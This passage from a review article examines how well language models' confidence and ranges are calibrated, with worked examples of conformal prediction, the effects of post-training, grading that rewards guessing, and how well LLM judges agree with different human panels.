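| Epstein and colleagues, estimation puzzles | 99% | about 65% |

No model reached its stated level in any of these tests. The models did best on the forecasts, perhaps because they had articles to consult, but some of those questions may have been easier than real forecasts. The paper's three examples include the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025 and a climate-finance target that governments agreed in 2024. Both figures were public before the article collection ended in August 2025.

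In Hobor and colleagues' test, better central estimates went along with better ranges, but the ranges were still unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a typical error of about 23%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 43% of the time. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 90% and 10%.

The stated level of confidence may also mean very little. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer to the estimation puzzles 63% of the time when Epstein and colleagues asked for 90% confidence, 59% when they asked for 95% and 64% when they asked for 99%. The researchers suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of the range of possible values, excluding the extremes. In the forecasting test the ranges were somewhat informative, since models tended to give wider ones when their estimates were further off. Coverage was worst for large numbers. It was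 above 80% for most models on quantities between 1 and 10, but mostly below 65% on those above 100,000.

Results differ on whether more reasoning helps. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from higher reasoning effort, in accuracy or in coverage. Some models looked better at low effort only because they left the harder questions unanswered. In the forecasting test, higher effort raised the coverage of three of the four models, from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. A plausible reason for the difference is that reasoning can help a forecaster weigh evidence but can't supply a health statistic that the model never learned. In the toxicity experiments, reasoning often made estimates of a group's opinion worse.

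Web search didn't help much with the population statistics either. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, it more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's error fell, but that could have been due to chance.

Human experts are often overconfident too, and none of the three studies tested them on the same questions. The results show that the models' ranges are too narrow, but not that an expert panel's ranges would be better.

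### Repairing a range with past errors

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, one can measure by how much and widen them. A method called conformal prediction does this using questions whose answers are already known. It works without access to the model's internals or a theory of why the ranges are wrong.

Suppose a health agency has a model estimate nine percentages that it already knows, with a 90% range for each. For every question it calculates

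s = |true value − estimate| / width of the range

and gets, in order of size, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0. If the estimate is in the middle of its range, the range contains the true value when s is at most 0.5. Only four of the nine ranges do.

The agency picks the value of s whose rank is 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9, which is 2.0. For a new question, the repaired range extends 2.0 times the width of the model's range on each side of the estimate. If the model estimates 30%, with a range of 28% to 32%, the width is 4 points and the repaired range is 30 ± 2.0 × 4, or 22% to 38%.

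This works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, its s is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. Nine times out of ten, it won't be the largest, and so the new range will contain the true value.

Hobor and colleagues calibrated this correction on 30% of their questions and tested it on the rest. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject, but the ranges became much wider. The multiplier, 2.0 in the example, was typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues say this makes the ranges two to five times as wide, but by their own formula the ranges become four to ten times as wide. With a multiplier of 5, the agency's range would run from 10% to 50%, which may be too wide to act on. Epstein and colleagues instead extended both ends of the range by a fixed amount, which also brought coverage close to the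 stated level.

A 95% range needs at least 19 questions with known answers, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of questions. The minimum of 15 that Hobor and colleagues recommend is therefore slightly too low for the 95% guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average, so ranges may be too wide for easy questions and too narrow for hard ones.

Conformal prediction also does not improve the central estimate. On a set of American health statistics, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. Widening the ranges would usually make them include the true values, but their centres would still be much too low.

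The method needs known true values to calibrate on, and nobody has these for many of the questions that people take to Delphi panels, such as sea-level rise in 2300 or the success rate of attacks with AI models that don't exist yet. One could calibrate on related quantities with known answers, such as the results on hacking tasks, but the guarantee would then depend on the model's errors being similar on both. The ransomware study gives reason to doubt that they are, because Claude's estimates were far from the human median on the kind of open-ended count that the hacking tasks don't include.

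## What a model's stated confidence says about expert disagreement

A model asked whether a claim is true may give a confidence level, such as "I am 80% sure". A reader might take this to mean that the claim has an 80% chance of being true, that there is an 80% chance that most experts accept it, or that 80% of experts accept it. The figure can be about right for one of these interpretations and badly wrong for another.

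### What "80% sure" can mean

In the earlier example, 60% of experts agree with the claim, 25% are uncertain and 15% disagree. A figure of 80% overestimates the share who agree by 20 points.

The stated confidence may be about right as the chance that most experts agree, depending on who counts as the experts. Most of the profession does agree, so a model that had learned the split should state 100% confidence that most experts agree. If the user has a particular panel in mind, its majority may differ from the profession's by chance. The table assumes a panel drawn at random from the profession.

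| Members of the panel | Chance that more than half agree |
|---|---|
| 5 | 68% |
| 17 | 80% |
| 25 (as in the physicians' study) | 85% |
| 43 (the average vote count in the economists' polls) | 91% |
| 101 | 98% |

If about 60% of experts agree with a claim, the chance that most of a panel agrees approaches 100% as the panel grows, but the share who agree stays at about 60%. A model's 98% confidence that most of a large panel agrees can therefore be justified, but a reader who mistakes it for near-unanimity will overlook the roughly 40% of experts who don't agree.

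The probability that a claim is true can't be inferred directly from the share of experts who accept it, since claims that 60% of experts accept may turn out to be true more or less than 60% of the time. For a claim about what a government should do, there may be no fact for the probability to describe, although the share of economists who agree is still well defined.

Even the exact shares don't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, give the example of a model that predicts a 50/50 split between contentment and sadness among people looking at Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. Half the viewers may see a peaceful evening while the other half think of a distant home, or every viewer may be torn between the two feelings. An even split among experts can be ambiguous in the same way.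 If two schools of thought are each sure of their answer, it helps to ask which school's assumptions fit the case, whereas more evidence helps if every expert finds the existing evidence evenly balanced.

### Confidence scores on the economists' questions

These meanings are easy to mix up in research too. Gürdal and Torul put the economists' propositions to 15 models and asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10, without specifying what the confidence was in. The models averaged 7.47 and the economists 5.78. Grok 4.1 averaged 8.4 but matched the panel's most common answer only 45.2% of the time.

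To compare confidence with success, Gürdal and Torul treated a confidence score of 8 as 80% and calculated the expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 60%, and is right on 60% of each half. The error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

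The error was 0.061 for GPT-5.2, the best model, 0.218 for the economists, and 0.391 for Grok 4.1. Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower error than the economists. But "success" meant matching the panel mode, whereas an economist's confidence presumably refers to whether their own view is correct. An economist who confidently holds a minority view therefore counts as badly calibrated even if they turn out to be right. The economists who reported the highest confidence did match the mode less often than those who were moderately confident. The comparison therefore shows that the models' scores better predict agreement with the majority, which is different from knowing how likely one is to be right.

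A model's confidence can help a user tell whether experts are divided if it falls when they are. The main model from each company was less confident when the economists disagreed more, but the size of the drop varied widely. When the standard deviation of the economists' votes rose by half a step on the five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 12 percentage points and Grok 4.1's by only 3 or 4. Some models used so little of the ten-value confidence scale that their scores could carry hardly any information. Claude 3 Haiku's scores varied about as much as if it had used just two of the ten values.

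On the most divisive third of the propositions, each extra point of confidence went with a match rate about 17 percentage points higher for Grok 4 and 7 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence had almost no relation to its match rate. So a confidence score can be informative about a panel, but a user would have to test the particular model to know whether it is.

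### How post-training changes confidence

A model's confidence can appear in its token probabilities, in a stated number, or in its wording. Most of the evidence on post-training concerns token probabilities.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented that the base model was reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. Later reports mostly omitted calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public documentation of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They argue that every benchmark should report calibration next to accuracy, because if two models are each right 90% of the time but only one signals which answers to doubt, that one is more useful.

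In the largest recent comparison, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to the base and post-trained versions of five open models. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show the share of answers at that level of confidence that were wrong.

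| | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

A well-calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of its confident answers. All five base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of that increase arises because post-trained models give far more confident answers overall. The share of confident answers that are wrong still rose by a factor of 3 to 10.

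The kind of sharpening described earlier would have this effect, because it raises an answer's probability without making the answer more likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues followed one Llama model through training and found that imitation first narrowed its probabilities. Preference training then widened the top answer's lead, even when that answer was wrong.

The size of the effect depends on the prompt. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format, and without it they made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base model. Qwen3 8B's increase was 35-fold in the main test but 10-fold in this one, even with the chat format, so the exact multiples are not very reliable. The models tested are also small by current standards.

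Asking the same question again does little to expose these errors, because repeated sampling produced the same false answer in 68% of cases. A common method of detecting errors measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Given one right and one wrong answer, this method identified the right one 78% of the time for base models but 51% of the time, about chance, for post-trained models.

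The problem also appears on exam questions. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that post-training raised the calibration error of Gemma 3 27B from 0.04 to 0.48 on a difficult multiple-choice exam, while its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

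Most users never see token probabilities, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the number an assistant states when asked is sometimes better calibrated than those probabilities. But its ordinary wording is a weak guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without a hedge.

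The same study included questions that didn't specify which person or thing they were about. Only 27 of 471 attempts to answer them mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. If models treat questions about expert opinion the same way, a user who asks what "doctors" think may get one specialty's view without any sign that the model had to choose.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of models' confident error to how tests award points. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Some errors like this are inevitable in pretraining, because a model can't work out a birthday it has hardly seen from the rest of the text. Their theory implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a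 base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a model could still learn after pretraining to say it doesn't know.

Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so training a model to do well on these tests teaches it to guess.

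The proposed remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, and zero from declining. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, a mistake costs one point. With a threshold of 0.9 it costs nine, and a model that is 80% sure should decline. Ordinary grading corresponds to a threshold of zero.

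Right-or-wrong grading also discourages a model from reporting disagreement. If the answer key for the divided claim is "agree", a model gets the full point for "agree" and nothing for explaining that experts split 60/25/15. Human raters may have the same effect, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers can counteract this, as OpenAI did when it told InstructGPT's annotators to reward humility.

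Differences between current models suggest that a high rate of guessing is avoidable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions, described in its *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining to answer scores zero, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and refusals.

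The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If each of these models answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 18 wrong answers and a rate of 4% about one. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

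A model can achieve a low rate without knowing much, by declining most of what it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%. Leaderboards therefore need to reward accuracy as well. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding wrong answers for 5%. By a rough calculation, a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and declines the rest would raise its index score by guessing on a question it would otherwise decline only if it were more than about 60% sure of the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the main rankings must change and that separate hallucination tests will not be enough, and this weighting is a small step in that direction.

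All these questions have known answers. A model trained to decline factual questions it can't answer correctly may still give a contested opinion without mentioning that experts disagree.

### Repairing the confidence figure

Since base models are often well calibrated, one repair is to mix some of the base model back in. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier did this by combining the parameters of the two versions. In the simplest form, each parameter becomes

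(1 − λ) × base value + λ × post-trained value

where λ = 1 gives the ordinary assistant. No further training is necessary. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show that calibration can improve without a loss of accuracy.

| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Accuracy, merged | Calibration error, post-trained | Calibration error, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tasks (λ = 0.9) | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
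| Graduate-level science (λ = 0.7) | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

The best mixture differed between the two tests, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might gain somewhat less. Merging also weakens a model's ability to follow instructions and makes toxic output more likely as the share of the base model grows. Only someone with both sets of parameters can merge them, so users of ChatGPT or Claude can't use this method.

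Better calibration only slightly improved predictions of how people's answers are spread. On SimBench, where 100 is a perfect match, the best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the post-trained version and 7.7 for the base model.

Another repair is to raise the model's temperature, which lowers its confidence without changing which answer comes first. Developers normally need questions with known answers to find the right temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, use the base model instead. When the base model and the assistant give the same answer, their method, Dual-Align, brings the assistant's confidence closer to the base model's. When their answers differ, matching the base model's confidence in the assistant's answer would make the assistant's confidence too low, so the method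 compares how steadily each model's preference builds up through its layers and adjusts the temperature to make the two more alike.

On exam questions, this cut the calibration error from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The Qwen result nearly matched the 2.3% that the researchers achieved by tuning the temperature on known answers.

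However, Dual-Align uses disagreement between two versions of a model, which does not directly measure disagreement between experts. It also finds a single temperature for all questions. This corrects general overconfidence, but it lowers the model's confidence by the same rule whether experts agree or disagree on a question.

Changing the training has had a more modest effect so far. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training can widen the lead of one answer over another, with a tighter limit where the model is uncertain. In a Mistral model, this produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard preference training. Fixes applied when the model is used, such as telling it to check its own answer, removed at most about 8% of confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the correct answers.

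### Asking for the spread instead

All these repairs are meant to make a model's stated confidence match the chance that its answer is correct. Someone who wants to know how many experts agree with a claim should ask the model for that share, and ask separately how likely the claim is to be true. In the tests on public opinion, asking a model for percentages worked better than having it simulate individual respondents, although even the best model's figures were noticeably off.

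Training can improve such estimates considerably. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, on questions that several people had answered, and compared its predicted distributions of answers with the real ones. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | American opinion polls | Safety ratings of chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.060 | 0.038 |
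| Rewarded for matching one person's answer | 0.182 | 0.129 |
| Trained to state the distribution | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Trained to list beliefs and their shares | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Rewarding a model for matching one person's answer made its predictions about three times worse than no training, because the model maximizes that reward by guessing the most common answer with full confidence.

In the most successful method, the model writes a list of up to four beliefs that people might hold, estimates how common each is, and predicts how the people holding it would answer. The training data contain people's answers but not their beliefs, so the method has to infer which belief lies behind an answer. Suppose the model thinks that half the viewers of Van Gogh's painting see a peaceful evening and have a 10% chance of answering "sadness", while the other half think of home and have an 80% chance.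 If a viewer answers "sadness", Bayes' rule gives the probability that they were thinking of home:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

That answer then counts mostly towards the model's prediction for people who think of home.

For a panel of specialists, such a list could separate the schools of thought behind a 60/25/15 split, which a single percentage can't do. But the training rewards only the predicted shares and answers, and doesn't check whether the description of a belief is true. For one landscape painting, the model gave a 37% share to a belief that led to sadness, which no annotator had chosen. It also predicted that 41% of the Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, but 80% did. Li and colleagues tested the method on survey respondents and on people rating conversations and pictures. To use it for cardiologists, researchers would first need many cardiologists'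 answers to the same questions.

### How readers respond to a hedge

A better confidence figure helps only if readers use it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people trusted a model more when it seemed more confident. People were likely to act on a wrong answer that sounded confident and to double-check a correct one that sounded hesitant.

That is sensible if the model's hedges are reliable. But with the hedges measured in *Wrong with Confidence*, checking only the hedged answers would catch about a quarter of the errors. More hedging alone isn't a solution, because if a model hedges everything, readers can't tell which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also mention the argument that accurate probabilities can mislead if the wording around them sounds unnatural, since people interpret a model's statements much as they would another person's.

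There is less evidence on answers that describe a spread of opinion. None of the studies discussed here tested whether people make better decisions after reading "60% of experts agree, 25% are uncertain and 15% disagree" than after reading "I am 80% sure". The first answer contains more information, but a reader may mistake the 60% for the chance that the claim is true.

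## Which humans do language-model judges agree with?

Evaluating language models takes far more judgements than specialists can supply. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 300 cases from a South African hospital. The comparison required four scores for each diagnosis, more than 10,000 in all. Specialists scored one diagnosis per case, and three LLM judges scored every diagnosis.

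Researchers usually defend using a language model as a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings on a sample. The correlation depends as much on who gave the ratings as on the judge, but readers tend to take a high correlation as a sign that the judge evaluates well, and developers then use its scores to choose between models.

### One judge and two panels

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration, using SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 summaries written by 16 programs, which each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. SummEval lists the experts' and crowdworkers' ratings separately, which few datasets do.

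Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes rate the summaries and compared each model's scores with each panel's mean. The largest model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The table gives averages over the four qualities.

| | Correlation with the experts | Correlation with the crowdworkers |
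|---|---|---|
| Judge with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Judge with 32 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member of the panel, against the rest of it | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The other panel's mean | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A judge 64 times as large gave ratings much closer to the experts' but no closer to the crowdworkers'. The largest model would therefore seem a fairly good judge if we had only the expert ratings, but useless if we had only the crowdworkers'.

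The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't clicking at random. A weak judge doesn't explain the mismatch either, because the experts' mean predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. SummEval reports that crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar marks on all four qualities, but they don't seem to have been rating its overall quality, since their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' overall score. Nor were they simply rewarding long or short summaries.

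Narayanan found a partial answer by analysing the sources of variation in the ratings. Which program wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The article explained 11% to 16% of the crowdworkers' variation, compared with about 6% by chance. The crowdworkers were apparently responding to something about the news story rather than to differences between the programs, which are what a benchmark of summarisers is supposed to measure. The usual check on a panel is its reliability, meaning how closely its average would agree with that of another panel of the same kind. This check would have missed the problem, because reliability on coherence was about 0.8 for both groups.

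The result doesn't show that crowdworkers judge badly. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. In the first round, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49), but in the second they agreed much more (0.71). Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the gap between the panels.

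A clerical error could also produce this pattern. If the crowdworkers' ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles before publication, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still vary by article, but the ratings would be unrelated to the program, the length and the experts' opinion. Narayanan checked the data by comparing the raters' agreement with published figures, but that check could not detect such a mix-up because the agreement would be unchanged. There is no evidence that this happened, but a near-zero correlation between two groups reading the same summaries is strange enough to make it worth checking.

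Evidence from machine translation supports the same general point. Narayanan cites a 2021 study in which Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and that some automatic metrics agreed more closely with the professionals. Such comparisons are rare because most datasets don't allow them. Of the 13 collections Narayanan examined, only SummEval supports the whole check item by item. DICES, a collection of safety ratings, also has several groups of people rating the same items, but all its answers come from one model, so it can't be used to test whether a panel distinguishes between models.

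### What the score leaves out

A judge whose scores correlate poorly with the experts' ratings may still be able to tell good summaries from bad ones. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the same 1,600 summaries with two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a score. They then used 1,280 of the summaries to fit a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the experts' median rating from a few dozen features of that activity. On the other 320, the probe agreed with the experts better than the judge's own score did in seven of eight comparisons, although on relevance the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

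The gap was largest for fluency. Gemma's scores had an alpha of −0.42 with the experts' ratings, which is worse than chance, and Qwen's had −0.11. The probes reached 0.56 and 0.60.

Most of that gap comes from how the judges used the rating scale. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma gave a 5 so rarely that it matched the experts on only 13% of them. Its instructions asked for no capitalisation errors, and all the summaries were in lower case, so Gemma may have followed the written criterion more literally than the experts did. Both judges still tended to give higher scores to the summaries the experts preferred. When Haldar and colleagues fitted a model to the experts' ratings using only each judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5, alpha rose to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. By this measure, 70% to 80% of the improvement came from learning how generous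 the experts were. The rest, a rise in alpha of about 0.2, came from information that the score didn't contain.

Even that remainder needs some caution. The same 16 programs wrote the summaries used to fit the probes and those used to test them, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise a program's style. The probes also learned only from the experts' ratings. Fitting other probes to the crowdworkers' ratings would have shown whether the judges' internal activity also contains whatever the crowdworkers were responding to.

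### One expert is not a fair match for an average

Studies of LLM judges often report that the judge agrees with experts more than the experts agree with each other. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate business decisions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. To validate the judge, they had 16 practising managers rate ten of the decisions from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as how well the decision was justified. Across these 40 items, Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158.

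The two figures aren't comparable, because averaging 16 ratings removes much of the individual taste and error in each one. Any ratings that track the managers' shared opinion, including another manager's, will correlate better with the managers' mean than with a single manager's ratings.

The size of this advantage is easy to work out. Put every manager's ratings on a scale with a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between any two managers. The covariance between one manager's ratings and the mean of k others is r. The variance of that mean is r + (1 − r)/k, by the formula for pooled errors that Amin and colleagues used. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together, so

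correlation with the mean of k others = r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this is 0.158 / √0.214, or about 0.34. A judge therefore has to exceed 0.34, not 0.158, to do better than a typical manager.

| Correlation between two experts | One expert with the mean of 3 others | With the mean of 15 others | With the mean of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
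| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The mistake matters most where experts disagree most. If two experts' judgements correlate at 0.70, it adds at most 0.14 to the judge's apparent advantage, but if they correlate at 0.16, it can make a judge that is no better than an expert look more than twice as good.

Claude also passes the fairer test, since 0.715 is about twice 0.34. Its estimated correlation with a single manager is about 0.33, again roughly twice the correlation between two managers. But the sample is small. If the 40 items were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.84, and they aren't independent, because they are four ratings of each of ten decisions. The managers also gave nearly everything high marks, averaging 4.58 out of 5, which leaves little variation for ratings to agree on. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge matched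 the managers' joint opinion more consistently than any manager matched another, but one pair of managers had a correlation of 0.88.

Medical studies make the same comparison, some better than others. Several measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, three clinicians and a jury of three language models, which decided by majority vote, judged whether answers met various criteria.

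| | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Jury and the clinicians' majority | 0.82 |
| Jury and a single clinician, on average | 0.73 |
| Two clinicians | 0.64 |

The better comparison is 0.73 with 0.64, because both figures measure agreement with one clinician. Comparing 0.82 with 0.64 would repeat the mistake. Even in the better comparison, the jury has an advantage because its verdict is a majority of three. The researchers note this and do not treat the result as evidence that the jury is more expert than the clinicians. They also picked this jury as the best of 455 possible combinations on the same 75 tasks, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

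*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a fairer benchmark, the majority vote of seven physicians on whether summaries of patients' records contained certain key facts. A jury of ten models reached a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.29, so the study shows that the jury is about as good as one physician, and perhaps better.

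Beating experts' agreement with each other can also be an easy test. *MedHELM* (2025) reports that a jury of models scored 0.47 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, above the clinicians' 0.43 with each other, and concludes that the jury can stand in for clinician raters. But BERTScore, which only measures how similar an answer is in meaning to a reference text, also beat the clinicians' score, with 0.44.

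An overall figure can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on answers to users showing signs of psychosis. The jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but it ranged from 0.34 on whether the answer embellished the user's delusions to 0.97 on whether it failed to refer the user to help. Gemini alone reached 0.75, so combining the models' votes did not improve agreement.

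### A jury against a second panel of doctors

Bassett and colleagues compared their language-model judges with people doing the same job. Panels of two specialists worked through each patient's file, agreed on a diagnosis and then scored one model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. A different panel re-scored 30 of the models' diagnoses, and a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored all 300. The table shows how the re-scoring panel's and the jury's scores each rank-correlate with the original panels' scores.

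| | Jury of three models | Second human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other diagnoses considered | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury may therefore predict what the original panel would have said about a model's diagnosis better than other specialists can. The comparison is fairer than most, because the jury and the second panel were compared with the same scores and neither saw the patients' files. But the original panels had just studied those files, and two human panels with the same information might well have agreed more.

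Thirty cases is also a small sample, so by a rough calculation the true value of the second panel's 0.40 correlation on diagnosis could be anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.67. On weighted kappa, which also counts how far apart two scores are, the jury's lead shrinks to 0.44 against 0.41 on diagnosis and 0.33 against 0.32 on patient safety. The jury ranked the diagnoses in nearly the right order but scored them about one point lower than the specialists did.

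### Similar rankings, different marks

Judges often rank answers much as experts do while giving quite different marks. The difference can go in either direction.

| | Scale | Judges' scores compared with experts' | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business decisions (Ozturk Birim and colleagues) | 1 to 5 | about 1 point lower | 0.72 |
| Hospital diagnoses (Bassett and colleagues) | 1 to 5 | about 1 point lower | 0.52 to 0.68 |
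| Advice to rice farmers | 1 to 7 | 1.4 to 2.3 points higher | 0.58 to 0.90 |

The last row comes from *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* by Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025). They had Claude Sonnet 4 analyse data from 28 Japanese rice fields, write advice for the farmers and then revise it ten times, adding new analyses each time. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions on seven criteria, in random order and without knowing which was which.

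Average scores for the advice rose at first and then fell in both groups. The scientists' scores peaked at the third revision and the models' at the fourth, so a developer who used the models to decide when to stop revising would have stopped only one revision late.

| | First version | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 | 5.18 |

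But after ten rounds of revision, the models rated the last version higher than the first, while the scientists rated it much lower. Subtracting a constant from the models' scores wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the gap between the groups grew from 1.1 points on the first version to 2.5 on the last.

The models' marks exceeded the scientists' most where the advice had become long and elaborate. The scientists' marks for conciseness fell from a peak of 4.8 to 2.3, while the models' fell only from 5.9 to 5.1. Later versions also discussed costs, although the data contained no prices. The models' marks for considering costs reached 6.9 out of 7, while the scientists' never exceeded 4.7. The models' marks can therefore have a high rank correlation with the scientists' across 11 versions and still favour more thorough advice than farmers, who have to read it during a break, may want.

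With the business decisions, the judge erred in the other direction. Claude's score was within one point of the managers' mean for only 57.5% of the items, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues call acceptable. A judge that gave every decision a 4 would be within one point whenever the managers' mean was at least 3, which is probably almost always. It would match the managers' scores much better than Claude did, but it couldn't rank the decisions. A team needs reliable rankings to choose the best of several answers, and reliable scores to decide whether an answer is good enough to use.

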